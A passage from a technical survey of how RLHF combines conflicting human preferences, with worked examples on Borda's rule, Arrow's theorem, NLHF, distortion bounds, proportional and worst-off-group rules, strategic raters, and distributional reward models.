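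Saravanan and colleagues also recommend letting raters state no preference. A 50–50 vote might come from two opposed camps, from raters who waver between the options, or from raters who have no view but have to pick one. Researchers can identify the camps by repeating the question and the raters with no view by letting them abstain. In simulations, only the two methods together reliably showed whether to average out the disagreement, personalise the responses or ask for more information. The simulations used the researchers' own model, which treats a rater's two answers as independent. Real raters may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make wavering raters appear to have firm preferences.

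### Choosing among three responses

Another option is to ask each person to pick the best of three responses. Suppose half of all readers like long answers and half like short ones, equally strongly. Each extra step in length is worth +s to one group and −s to the other. Every pairwise vote between short, medium and long answers splits 50–50, whatever the value of s. But if readers choose from all three at once, the medium answer's share depends on s. It gets 33% of the votes when s is 0, 24% when s is 1 and 5% when s is 3.

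Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, apply a theorem from econometrics to show how far this goes. One choice among three or more responses from each of infinitely many anonymous people determines the whole distribution of preferences, and therefore also the average. The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and people differ only in the weights.
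- The features can vary freely, including among responses that are nearly identical.
- Which responses a person sees doesn't depend on that person's preferences.
- Very extreme weights are rare enough.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which allows people to have any utilities for a fixed list of responses. This also relies on raters making Boltzmann-rational mistakes. If the minority in Y never erred, multiplying all their utilities by 100 would change the average but none of their rankings, however many responses they ranked.

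Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that pairs are fundamentally insufficient for learning diverse preferences. Their counterexample, which has the same structure as the example about length, shows that pairs can't determine the distribution of preferences. It doesn't show that pairs can't determine the average, because the average preference in it is zero for every value of s. Pairs can determine the average under the same assumptions, because the logistic function is nearly straight around zero. Suppose two responses differ in the same ways as A and B but only a hundredth as much. In population Y, the gaps would shrink to 0.01 and −0.1, and the version closer to A would get 49.76% of the vote, which correctly indicates that the average preference favors B. But it would take well over 100,000 votes to distinguish this from a tie, and it's not clear how to write an answer that is one hundredth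 more cautious.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each person made one choice between short phrases, and an algorithm tried to recover the personalities and train a model for each. For the two opposites, the best model's accuracy rose from 52% and 55% with pairs to 58% for both with triples. Models trained with known personalities reached 76% and 77%, so the third option closed only part of the gap, even in a simulation that matched the theory. InstructGPT's rankings were long enough for the theorem to apply, but its developers split them into pairs.

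### Linking answers to raters

A developer who knows which answers came from the same person could in principle fit a reward for each person and average the results. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that this would require each person to make at least as many different comparisons as the reward has features. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the language model Mistral 7B, whereas the opening turns in PRISM yield about 28 comparisons per person.

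Shirali and colleagues found a use for just two linked answers per person. Standard training assumes that the share of votes for A is σ(average gap). They add the next term in the expansion that matters:

share of votes for A ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) · v

where m is the average gap, v is its variance across people, and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Linked answers make it possible to estimate v. Suppose half of all raters find A better by 2 and half are indifferent. A gets 69% of the vote, from which standard training infers a gap of 0.80, although the true average is 1. The corrected formula gives 1.01.

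The approximation only works when people's gaps are fairly similar. With the true average and variance for population Y, the formula predicts that A will get 108% of the vote.

#### One label from every type

Exact recovery is possible if the developer can sort raters into a known set of equally common types and have one person of each type judge every pair. The trick is to keep only the unanimous judgments. For a rater with gap d, the odds of choosing A are eᵈ. Independent odds multiply, so

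P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = exp(sum of the gaps)

The logarithm of this ratio is the average gap times the number of types.

Suppose there are three equally common types of rater. Two find A better by 1, and the third finds B better by 3. The average preference favours B by 1/3, but A gets 50.3% of the individual votes. When one rater of each type compares A and B, all three agree only 9% of the time, and 73% of those unanimous judgments are for B. The log-odds of A among the unanimous judgments are therefore −1, which is three times the average gap, as the formula requires.

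However, the developer throws away 91% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that methods like DPO that train the policy directly on the comparisons cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types, any loss function for such a method that guarantees finding the best policy must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. A developer can avoid the waste by fitting a separate reward model for each type, averaging them and relabelling the data, but this requires training and storing several models.

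In a test with three simulated types who preferred different lengths, the unanimous judgments raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the researchers kept resampling the simulated raters' answers to each pair until all three agreed, so the comparison leaves out the method's main drawback, the loss of judgments when raters disagree. The types were also known in advance, whereas a developer working with real people would have to find out what the types are and who belongs to each.

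#### The privacy cost

All of these methods require a record of which answers came from the same person. Replacing names with numbers offers only limited protection, because a person's opinions on politics, health and religion, linked across many prompts, may be enough to identify them. Shirali and colleagues' correction requires much less than a full history, so a developer could label pairs of answers as coming from the same person and then delete the identifiers, but could not later fit a reward for each person.

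### Changing the loss instead of the data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, keep the anonymous comparisons and change how the reward model learns from them. In place of the usual logarithmic loss, they use

loss(r) = −(1/N) Σ sign(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

which only counts how often the reward model ranks the chosen response above the rejected one, and ignores the size of the difference. With enough data, the best reward under this loss sides with the majority on every pair, provided that the majorities are consistent with one another.

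The order is then also correct for average utility if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, that is, if a deviation in one direction is as common as the same deviation in the other. With symmetry, the vote is 50–50 when the average gap between two responses is zero, and a response's share of the vote rises as the gap moves in its favor, so the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility. Symmetry is much easier to satisfy than Siththaranjan and colleagues' condition that deviations be independent across responses. For instance, it allows someone who dislikes one cautious answer to dislike them all.

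The usual loss can fail even when symmetry holds, because it gives less weight to people with firm preferences. Aouad and colleagues show that, when differences in features are normally distributed, it recovers a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs, where p is the chance that they choose one of the two responses. Someone split 60–40 on every pair has a weight of 0.24, compared with about 0.01 for someone split 99–1.

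Population Y isn't symmetric. Most people are 1.98 above the average and a few are 9.02 below it, so the Sign Estimator would pick A and get the average wrong. It would leave out the college grant in the earlier example for the same reason. The method corrects a real distortion, but it can't help a minority with a great deal at stake, and helping such minorities is what makes average utility attractive.

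The method also has practical drawbacks. The loss is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it directly, and Aouad and colleagues substitute a smooth curve that approximates it. They prove that the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. The method also recovers only the direction of the average preference, not its size, so the developer still has to tune the KL penalty.

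Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, created by giving GPT-4o-mini real people's answers to a long survey. With 200,000 comparisons, the standard reward disagreed with the true average on 11.6% of response pairs and the Sign Estimator on 8.2%. This is a 29% reduction, although the paper's text puts it at about 40%. The Sign Estimator also beat a method that used the raters' identities to sort them into groups. These results are encouraging because the simulated people's preferences were not forced to be symmetric, but language models playing survey respondents may disagree in milder and more regular ways than the respondents would.

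### Asking how much people care

The most direct approach is to ask people to rate each response numerically. If people could report their utilities, ordinary least-squares regression would recover the average utility of each response regardless of hidden context, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. In population Y, the reported gaps of 1 and −10 would average to −0.98. Random errors in the ratings would cancel out over many people.

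Differences in how people use the scale would not average out. If the minority in Y are reserved and report their gap as −3, the average becomes 0.28 in favour of A. A common remedy is to divide each person's ratings by that person's standard deviation. Over many prompts, this keeps the information about which questions matter most to each person, but it assumes that everyone cares equally overall. People can also gain influence by exaggerating their ratings.

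Money might provide a more meaningful scale. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five people how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected over 25,000 such judgments. The raters estimated that each judgment took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. The argument for the extra effort is that comparisons don't measure how much an error matters. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and just as many prefer one without dangerous medical advice, so the choice rates can't show that the medical error is worse.

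A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. This is evidence that the amounts aren't just noise, though the first model had an advantage because it was tested on the same kind of answer it was trained on.

Whitfill and Slocum want to measure a single developer's preferences, and money suits that purpose better than it suits averaging across people. For example, students who need a college grant can afford to pay the least for information about it. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, which reduces the effect of wealth but brings back the assumption that everyone cares equally.

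#### Response times

People also reveal how strongly they prefer an option by how quickly they choose it. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model from psychology in which evidence for one option or the other builds up until it reaches a threshold. A larger difference in utility leads to a faster decision. If we ignore the times, the model's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

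In this model, people in population X take equally long on average whether they pick A or B. In population Y, those who pick B take about a third less time, because many of them belong to the minority that feels strongly. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together determine the average preference, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. Their estimator counts each choice as +1 or −1 and multiplies it by a weight that depends on the response time.

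The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so a person who decides hastily would appear to have strong preferences. It worked well on real data about choices between payments at different dates, where the options take seconds to read. Two long chatbot answers may take minutes to read, and differences in reading speed could easily hide the differences in decision time. The basic model leaves out such delays, although Echenique and colleagues discuss an adjustment for them.

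### What public datasets record

Each entry in HH-RLHF, one of the most widely used datasets, contains a conversation, two possible responses and a rater's choice between them. It doesn't identify the rater, so researchers can't tell whether conflicting choices came from different raters or the same one. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify raters either, but MultiPref and PRISM do.

PRISM comes closest to what these methods need, because its participants also scored each of up to four responses to the opening prompt. A researcher could turn these scores into rankings of three or more responses, or compare how different people use the scale. PRISM also contains some exact repeats, like those Ghafouri and colleagues used to look for inconsistency. Echenique and colleagues report that the standard datasets for training language models don't include response times, although a website that collects comparisons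 could record them with very little extra work.

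## Rules for combining raters' preferences

Even a developer who knew every rater's utilities would have to decide how to combine them. Standard RLHF defaults to roughly Borda's rule. Other rules are designed to respect majorities, find a policy that no other policy beats, help the worst-off group, or give each group its share of the answers. Researchers can prove what each rule guarantees, but each guarantee requires giving up something else.

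### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings has all the properties one would want. Take three or more options, and a rule that turns the rankings of a finite group of voters into one group ranking. Arrow set these conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of rankings.
- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the group.
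- The group's order of A and B depends only on how the voters order A and B.
- No single voter always gets their way.

No rule meets all four.

If raters choose without error and the reward model can give any response any score, fitting a reward to their choices is a rule of this kind. It fails the third condition because adding a third response can reverse the order of the first two. By Arrow's theorem, any other method of turning rankings into rewards could meet the third condition only by giving up one of the others.

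In other respects, Arrow's theorem doesn't transfer directly to fitted rewards, because Arrow's voters submit only rankings, while raters who make Boltzmann-rational mistakes also reveal something about how strong their preferences are. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe a common way around the theorem, which is to combine numbers instead of orderings. Ranking responses by average utility meets all four of Arrow's conditions when they are restated for utilities, but requires comparing utilities between people.

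The first condition may also be stronger than RLHF needs. If answers differ only in length and each rater prefers answers closer to their own ideal length, the majority votes of an odd number of raters always form a consistent ranking. Also, a language model needs a policy rather than a group ranking, and a policy can give different answers at random.

### Unanimity and majority votes

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* tests reward fitting against two requirements from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. Under pairwise majority consistency, the rewards must reproduce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists.

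A reward model that can give any response any score passes the first test but fails the second. In the earlier example with five raters, majorities ranked A over B over C, but the fitted reward put B first. If the reward has to be a weighted sum of fixed features, a fit with Bradley–Terry or almost any other convex loss can fail both tests.

A method that learns only from raters' choices can still contradict a preference they all share, as in this example adapted from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026). Two thirds of raters care only about warmth, and one third care only about precision. They compare three answers without error.

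| Answer | Warmth | Precision | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friendly | 3 | −4 | 0.47 |
| Gushing | 4 | −6 | 0.94 |

Two thirds of the raters choose the warmer answer in every pair, so the best fit makes the reward rise by the same amount from plain to friendly as from friendly to gushing, even though the first step adds three units of warmth and the second adds only one. The only weights that produce this fit subtract 0.47 points for each unit of warmth or precision. The reward therefore ranks these three answers as the majority does, but it does so by penalizing both qualities. An answer with five more units of both warmth and precision than the plain one would please every rater, yet it would score 4.7 points lower than the plain one.

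No rater has compared that answer with anything. The rule can also fail on answers that raters did compare. If we add a fourth answer that is better than the plain one by 0.01 on both features, every rater picks it over the plain answer. But the fitted weights are still negative, at about −0.07 and −0.19, so the fourth answer gets the lower reward. If it is better by 0.1 instead, the fit ranks it correctly. In this example, the violation among compared answers is tiny, and the main danger is in how the reward scores new ones.

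A more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem entirely. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks with limited weights, some set of comparisons still produces a violation. They tailor the comparisons to the limits of each model, so their result doesn't show that a large network trained on ordinary data often contradicts unanimous raters.

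Fitting the reward to majority verdicts instead of individual votes restores majority consistency, but not Pareto optimality. Sometimes no weighted sum can agree with every majority, so the rule has to overrule at least one. Because it uses only the winner of each comparison, it treats unanimous and narrow votes alike and can overrule a unanimous one.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* therefore proposes a rule that passes both tests. The rule counts how many other responses each response beats by majority, then fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the remaining response with the most wins, among those that a weighted sum of features could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. The number of small optimisation problems to solve grows with the square of the number of responses. The rule also requires knowing which response the majority prefers in every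 pair, but most real comparisons have only one rater. It assumes, too, that each rater's ranking follows a weighted sum of the same features.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) drops that last assumption. (They also point out a wrong value, which they say can be corrected, in the original proof that the Bradley–Terry fit fails.) Their method adds a correction to each response's score and looks for the smallest corrections that make the rewards obey the axioms. The corrections exist only for responses in the data, so a second version also penalises the weighted sum for each pair it gets wrong without them. On a real dataset with labels from individual raters, the resulting weighted sum violated unanimous and majority preferences 16% less often than the usual fit. This gain is modest, and it doesn't show whether a policy trained on the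 new reward would behave differently.

### How much average utility a rule can lose

Axioms show whether a rule can go wrong, but not how badly. Gölz and colleagues measure this by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method achieves. A method with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best possible average utility. They assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that everyone is Boltzmann-rational with the same β.

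If each rater makes only one comparison, then even with unlimited raters no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

The proof hides a good response among many mediocre ones. Suppose β = 5. One fifth of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. A then gets almost exactly half the votes against any other response:

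0.2 × σ(5) + 0.8 × σ(−0.5) = 0.50

The other responses also split the vote evenly among themselves. Because all hundred responses tie, the votes don't distinguish A from the rest, and any method will probably pick a different response. A's average utility is 0.20, which is 2.5 times the others' average of 0.08.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for Borda's rule |
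|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

The true figure for Borda's rule lies between the last two columns. For large β, it is at least about β, which is twice the minimum. Collecting several comparisons from each rater could in principle give a better result, but only with a rule that can pick a response that loses every majority contest. Neither Borda's rule nor NLHF, the method described next, does that.

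These ratios depend on where zero is, and raters' choices don't determine where to put it. If every response in the example were worth 1 more to everyone, the averages would be 1.20 and 1.08, and the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.1. Distortion is therefore better for comparing methods than for predicting how much real users would lose.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko et al., 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses to a prompt and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The method, NLHF, aims for a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time against those of any other policy. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each choose a policy and try to have its responses preferred.

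If one response beats every other by majority vote, NLHF without a KL penalty always gives that response. In the example with five raters, it picks A. The method differs more from ordinary majority rule when the votes form a cycle. Suppose 40% of raters rank A over B over C, 35% rank B over C over A, and 25% rank C over A over B. A beats B with 65% of the vote, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 60%. If a policy always gives the same response, a majority of raters will therefore prefer another one.

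The equilibrium gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Against a rival that always gives A, it ties half the time, loses some votes when it gives B and wins some when it gives C:

0.5 × 50% + 0.2 × 35% + 0.3 × 60% = 50%

The sums for B and C also come to 50%. Standard RLHF would give B every time, because B has the highest Borda score.

Munos and colleagues argue that mixing is fairer to a divided population and less sensitive to small changes. In their example of a cycle, three types of people are almost equally common, and a tiny shift in their shares makes RLHF switch completely from one response to another, while the equilibrium barely moves. But this advantage is specific to cycles. With only two responses, NLHF always gives the majority's choice, even if the majority is 51%. In the earlier example, it would leave out the college grant, just as RLHF does.

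To train a model this way, the current policy writes one response and an opponent writes another. The reward is the preference model's estimate of the probability that the first response would win. A policy trained only to beat its latest version could cycle endlessly from A to C to B and back to A. To avoid this, one version of the algorithm, Nash-MD, uses a blend of the current policy and the original one as the opponent. Munos and colleagues proved that the final policy converges to the equilibrium in a simplified setting where the policy is a table of probabilities.

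They also add a KL penalty for both players, which makes the equilibrium unique. It satisfies

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(P(y beats π)/τ)

This is the formula for the best RLHF policy, except that a response's win rate against the policy itself replaces its reward. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, which economists use to describe players who make mistakes.

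#### The guarantee

NLHF attains the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee with one comparison per rater, provided there are enough raters. Gölz and colleagues' proof is short. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β

Let u be a person's utility for NLHF's response and v the same person's utility for a response from the best possible policy. Averaged over people and responses, the left side of the inequality is at least zero, because no policy beats NLHF's. The right side is therefore also at least zero, so NLHF's average utility is at least 4ℓ times the best policy's. The ratio 1/(4ℓ) equals the lower bound above.

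The argument still works if both policies must stay within a fixed KL divergence of a reference policy. RLHF's distortion, by contrast, can grow exponentially with β in the case described earlier, where raters mostly compared responses that the model rarely gives. NLHF avoids this because its preference model compares the two responses directly, instead of scoring each one by how it did against the other responses in the data.

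#### A guarantee for each group

NLHF's guarantee covers the average over everyone, so a small group could still do very badly. Training a separate policy for each group solves this if the groups don't overlap. But a user who is both over 60 and a doctor belongs to two groups and can get only one answer, and training a policy for every combination of 20 groups could require about a million policies.

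*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extends the guarantee to overlapping groups. Its algorithm keeps one set of answer probabilities for each group and uses a weighted mix of the sets for a user's groups to answer that user. Each comparison updates the sets for every group the rater belongs to. With enough data, every group's distortion falls to the same bound, measured against the best single set of probabilities for that group. Small groups need more data overall, but adding more groups increases the amount needed only slightly.

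They tested this on survey data in which 3,369 people had rated four coffees. The algorithm saw one simulated comparison from each person in the training data. Its distortion in the worst-served of six overlapping groups averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF and 1.12 for picking coffees at random. Serving the population's overall preference, as NLHF does, had therefore left some groups worse off than random choice. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, which probably makes the method look better. In a second test, on synthetic ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", the figures were 1.07 for their method, 1.36 for NLHF and 1.74 for random choice.

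Using the method on a chatbot requires knowing which groups each user belongs to. For users who don't provide this information, the guarantee is no better than NLHF's.

### Helping the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start from a different aim. They want the policy whose least satisfied group is as satisfied as possible. Their algorithm first sorts the feedback into groups, alternating between assigning feedback to the group whose reward explains it best and refitting each group's reward. It then looks for the policy π that maximises

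min over groups g of [average of r_g(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)]

They motivate this with a theorem about standard RLHF. A single fitted reward must differ from a group's true reward, and the difference is larger when the group's preferences are more unusual and smaller when the group supplies a larger share of the data.

In their first experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on movie reviews. The majority wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, while a minority wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone. Standard RLHF produced very positive reviews but didn't satisfy the preference for short ones. They report that their method did better than existing ones, both in this experiment and on Tulu2-7B, a larger model. But a review can easily be both short and positive, so this test doesn't force a choice between the groups. It shows that training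 on a single reward can leave a minority's preference unmet even when meeting it would barely affect the majority.

The college grant is worth −1 to 80% of users and +10 to the other 20%, so the developer has to choose between the two groups' preferences. Which policy is best for the worst-off group depends on how the developer sets the zero point and scale of these values.

| How the developer sets utilities | High-income users (without, with) | Low-income users (without, with) | Best policy for the worst-off group |
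|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0, −1 | 0, 10 | Leave the grant out |
| Each group's run from 0 to 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Include it half the time |
| Low-income users start 20 lower | 0, −1 | −20, −10 | Always include it |

In the first row, a rule meant to protect the disadvantaged keeps the grant from them because the numbers only measure how much people gain or lose from the answer. By that measure, the worst-off people are the high-income users who have to read an extra paragraph. The third row gives the result most supporters of the rule would expect, but it requires information about people's lives that comparisons of chatbot answers don't contain.

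Park and colleagues describe a family of rules that runs from the average to the minimum:

combined reward = (1/α) · log[average over raters of exp(α · r)]

As α approaches zero, the rule gives the ordinary average, and as α goes to minus infinity, it gives the lowest reward. With the utilities as given, the rule includes the grant for α from about −0.19 to 0 and leaves it out for lower α. A developer could use a mildly negative α to give some priority to people who do badly without giving every small group a veto. But the right value depends on the units of reward, which are also arbitrary.

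### Giving each group its share

Under a proportional rule, if 30% of raters like one answer best, the model should give that answer about 30% of the time. The simplest way to do this is to pick a rater at random and give that person's favourite, but this requires knowing everyone's favourite, which pairwise win rates alone don't reveal. For example, if half of raters rank A over B over C and half rank C over B over A, every pair splits 50–50. The same is true if half rank B over A over C and half rank C over A over B. But B is nobody's favourite in the first population and half the raters' favourite in the second.

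Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, work with what the win rates do show. Raters whose favourite is A will choose A over anything, so their share of the population can't exceed A's lowest win rate. The rule gives each response a probability proportional to its lowest win rate. In the example with the cycle, this recovers the true shares exactly:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
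| Standard RLHF | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| NLHF | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Proportional | 40% | 35% | 25% |

In the two populations with 50–50 votes, the rule gives each response a third of the time, so B gets a third even when nobody likes it best. Some error of this kind is unavoidable because, with M responses, no rule that uses only win rates can guarantee each group more than 2/M of its share.

A proportional rule also can't always pick the response that beats every other by majority vote, because other groups are entitled to their shares. Kim and colleagues add a setting that moves smoothly between proportionality and choosing the majority winner. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. At the most proportional setting, every group got at least 49% of its share, and the recommended movie beat a random one 60% of the time. Recommendations from RLHF and NLHF beat a random movie 78%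 and 77% of the time, but these methods gave some groups none of their share.

The evidence from language models is weaker. When Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to name a favourite colour, the worst-served group got 9% of its share, compared with almost none under DPO. On more realistic prompts, with groups that differed in expertise, the worst-served group got 14%, compared with 13% under DPO.

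Proportionality makes most sense for matters of taste. If 5% of raters think that Zuma is still president of South Africa, few people would want the model to say so 5% of the time. Proportionality doesn't work well for the grant either. The model would mention it in a random 20% of answers, so four out of five low-income students still wouldn't hear about it.

### Raters who vote strategically

So far we have assumed that raters are honest, though sometimes careless. But a rater who cares about the result may do better by lying, and this is easy under Borda's rule. Suppose three raters rank A over B over C, and two rank B over A over C. If all five are honest, A has a Borda score of 0.8 and B has 0.7. If the two who prefer B claim to like C better than A, A's score falls to 0.6, B's stays at 0.7, and B wins. These are the same votes that made a reward model overrule the majority in the earlier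 discussion of Borda's rule, so two of the raters in that example could equally have been lying.

The lie works because Borda's rule counts A's losses to C, a response that nobody wants. The lie would gain nothing here under NLHF, since A still beats both of the others by three votes to two. But Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule that always picks a single winner from three or more possible winners can reward lying, unless one voter decides the outcome. In Kim and colleagues' movie data, a group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under NLHF and about 0.1 under a mostly proportional version of their rule.

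Rules that protect the worst-off can be even easier to manipulate. In an example from Park and colleagues, raters state the probability that each of two answers is the better one. The rule takes the lowest probability any rater gives each answer, then rescales the two to add up to one. All but one of the raters give the first answer 20%. If the last rater honestly gives it 60%, the combined figure is 33%. By claiming about 87% instead, that rater can raise the combined figure to 60%, however many other raters there are.

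Park and colleagues propose using the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory to charge raters for their influence. The mechanism picks the combined opinion with the smallest total distance from all the raters' reports. Each rater pays for the distance their report adds between the combined opinion and the other raters' reports.

A simplified version has three raters and uses squared distances, so the combined opinion is the average of the raters' opinions. Two raters give the first answer 20%, and the third truly believes 60%.

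| Third rater reports | Combined opinion | Distance from the third rater's true opinion | Charge | Total cost to the third rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 33% | 0.071 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| 100% | 47% | 0.018 | 0.142 | 0.160 |

If the third rater exaggerates, the result moves closer to what they want, but their charge rises by more than they gain. Each rater does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report.

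This holds only if raters care about nothing except the charge and the distance between their true opinion and the combined one. The developer also has to know how raters measure that distance and how they weigh it against money. The same charge would deter a poor rater more than a rich one. Raters who coordinate their reports can also often defeat such mechanisms. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect the charge as a tax, or that a company could adjust raters' pay. The charge seems unnecessary for ordinary contractors, because they see a small random share of the comparisons and have little stake in the result. The risk of manipulation is greater when a chatbot learns from its users' votes and an organised group wants to change what it says about, for example, an election.

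### Letting the public write the principles

A developer can ask people to agree on written principles and then train the model to follow them, instead of combining people's judgments of particular answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. OpenAI funded ten experiments in democratic input the same year. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, and compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out the models' intended behaviour.

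These exercises also need a rule for combining votes. Anthropic's rule favoured statements that groups with different opinions agreed on and left out those that divided them. This is a reasonable way to find common ground, but it omits the statements that reveal conflict, and a model trained without them will still have to answer questions on those subjects.

Principles that everyone accepts can also conflict with one another. Most people would agree that a chatbot should leave out irrelevant information and tell people about help they may be entitled to, but these principles conflict in the case of the college grant. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter that compares responses, so the problems described in this section arise for principles too. A reward fitted to the principles' votes can score an answer higher when it is both less helpful and more toxic. Hollender and Kraiczy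 consider Pareto optimality more relevant here than with ordinary raters, because a handful of principles will agree on a comparison much more often than a large crowd will.

General principles mostly move the conflict to their wording, their relative weights, and whoever applies them to particular answers. A specific principle, such as "Mention financial aid whenever a student might qualify, even if most readers don't need it", can settle the conflict because it leaves little to argue about. People can also give reasons for a principle before they vote on it, which a choice between two chatbot answers doesn't allow. But somebody has to think of financial aid in advance, and a chatbot that answers millions of questions will run into many conflicts that nobody wrote a principle for.

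## Reward models that represent more than one preference

Every rule for combining raters produces one policy, so somebody loses when preferences conflict. A reward model can instead keep part of the disagreement, either as a range of scores for each response or as a different score for each user. (Chakraborty and colleagues' method for helping the worst-off group also fits several rewards, but it merges them into one policy at the end.)

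### A range of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda theorem, also proposed distributional preference learning as a remedy. Their reward model outputs a probability distribution over utilities for each response. A wide distribution means the response's utility depends heavily on hidden context, such as who is judging it.

In the mean-and-variance version, the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. To predict a comparison, we imagine drawing one utility for each response and asking which is higher. The loss for a comparison in which the rater chose y⁺ over y⁻ is

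−log Φ([μ(x, y⁺) − μ(x, y⁻)] / √[σ(x, y⁺)² + σ(x, y⁻)²])

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A categorical version replaces the bell curve with a probability for each value on a fixed list of utilities, so it can also represent two opposed camps.

The vote on one pair of responses isn't enough to infer the spread, because a 60–40 split fits either a small difference in means with little spread or a larger difference with more spread. Votes on several pairs can be enough. Suppose a good response has a mean of 2, a bad one has a mean of −2, and both have σ = 1. A bland response with mean 0 and σ = 1 loses to the good one 92% of the time and beats the bad one 92% of the time. A divisive response with mean 0 and σ = 5 loses to the good one only 65% of the time and beats the bad one only 65% of the time.

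The fitted mean still differs from the average utility. If users choose without error, 20% of them vote for the answer that mentions the college grant. To fit this vote, the model must put the grant answer's mean below the other answer's by 0.84 times the combined spread, so it still ranks the grant answer lower, even though that answer has the higher average utility. Careless mistakes also widen the distribution, so a large σ doesn't show that people want different things.

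To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the share of variance that the responses themselves explain:

r² = (variance of μ across responses) / (variance of μ across responses + average σ²)

They tested this on HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that mixes judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 on the harmlessness comparisons. On the combined data, without labels saying which instruction the rater had followed, r² fell to 0.53, so the method detected that the inputs were missing something. The categorical model showed the same pattern, with lower values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A developer can use r² to compare datasets, but no particular value shows that raters disagree.

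#### Scoring by the low end of the range

A developer can also use the spread to score responses cautiously. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the first percentile of their distributions, which is μ − 2.33σ for a bell curve. A response with μ = 2 and σ = 2 scores −2.7, so it ranks below one with μ = 0 and σ = 0.5, which scores −1.2.

They used several reward models to score pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, and counted how often the harmful one scored higher. They also checked how often each model agreed with raters about which of two ordinary responses was more helpful.

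| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by the first percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
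| Categorical, scored by the first percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

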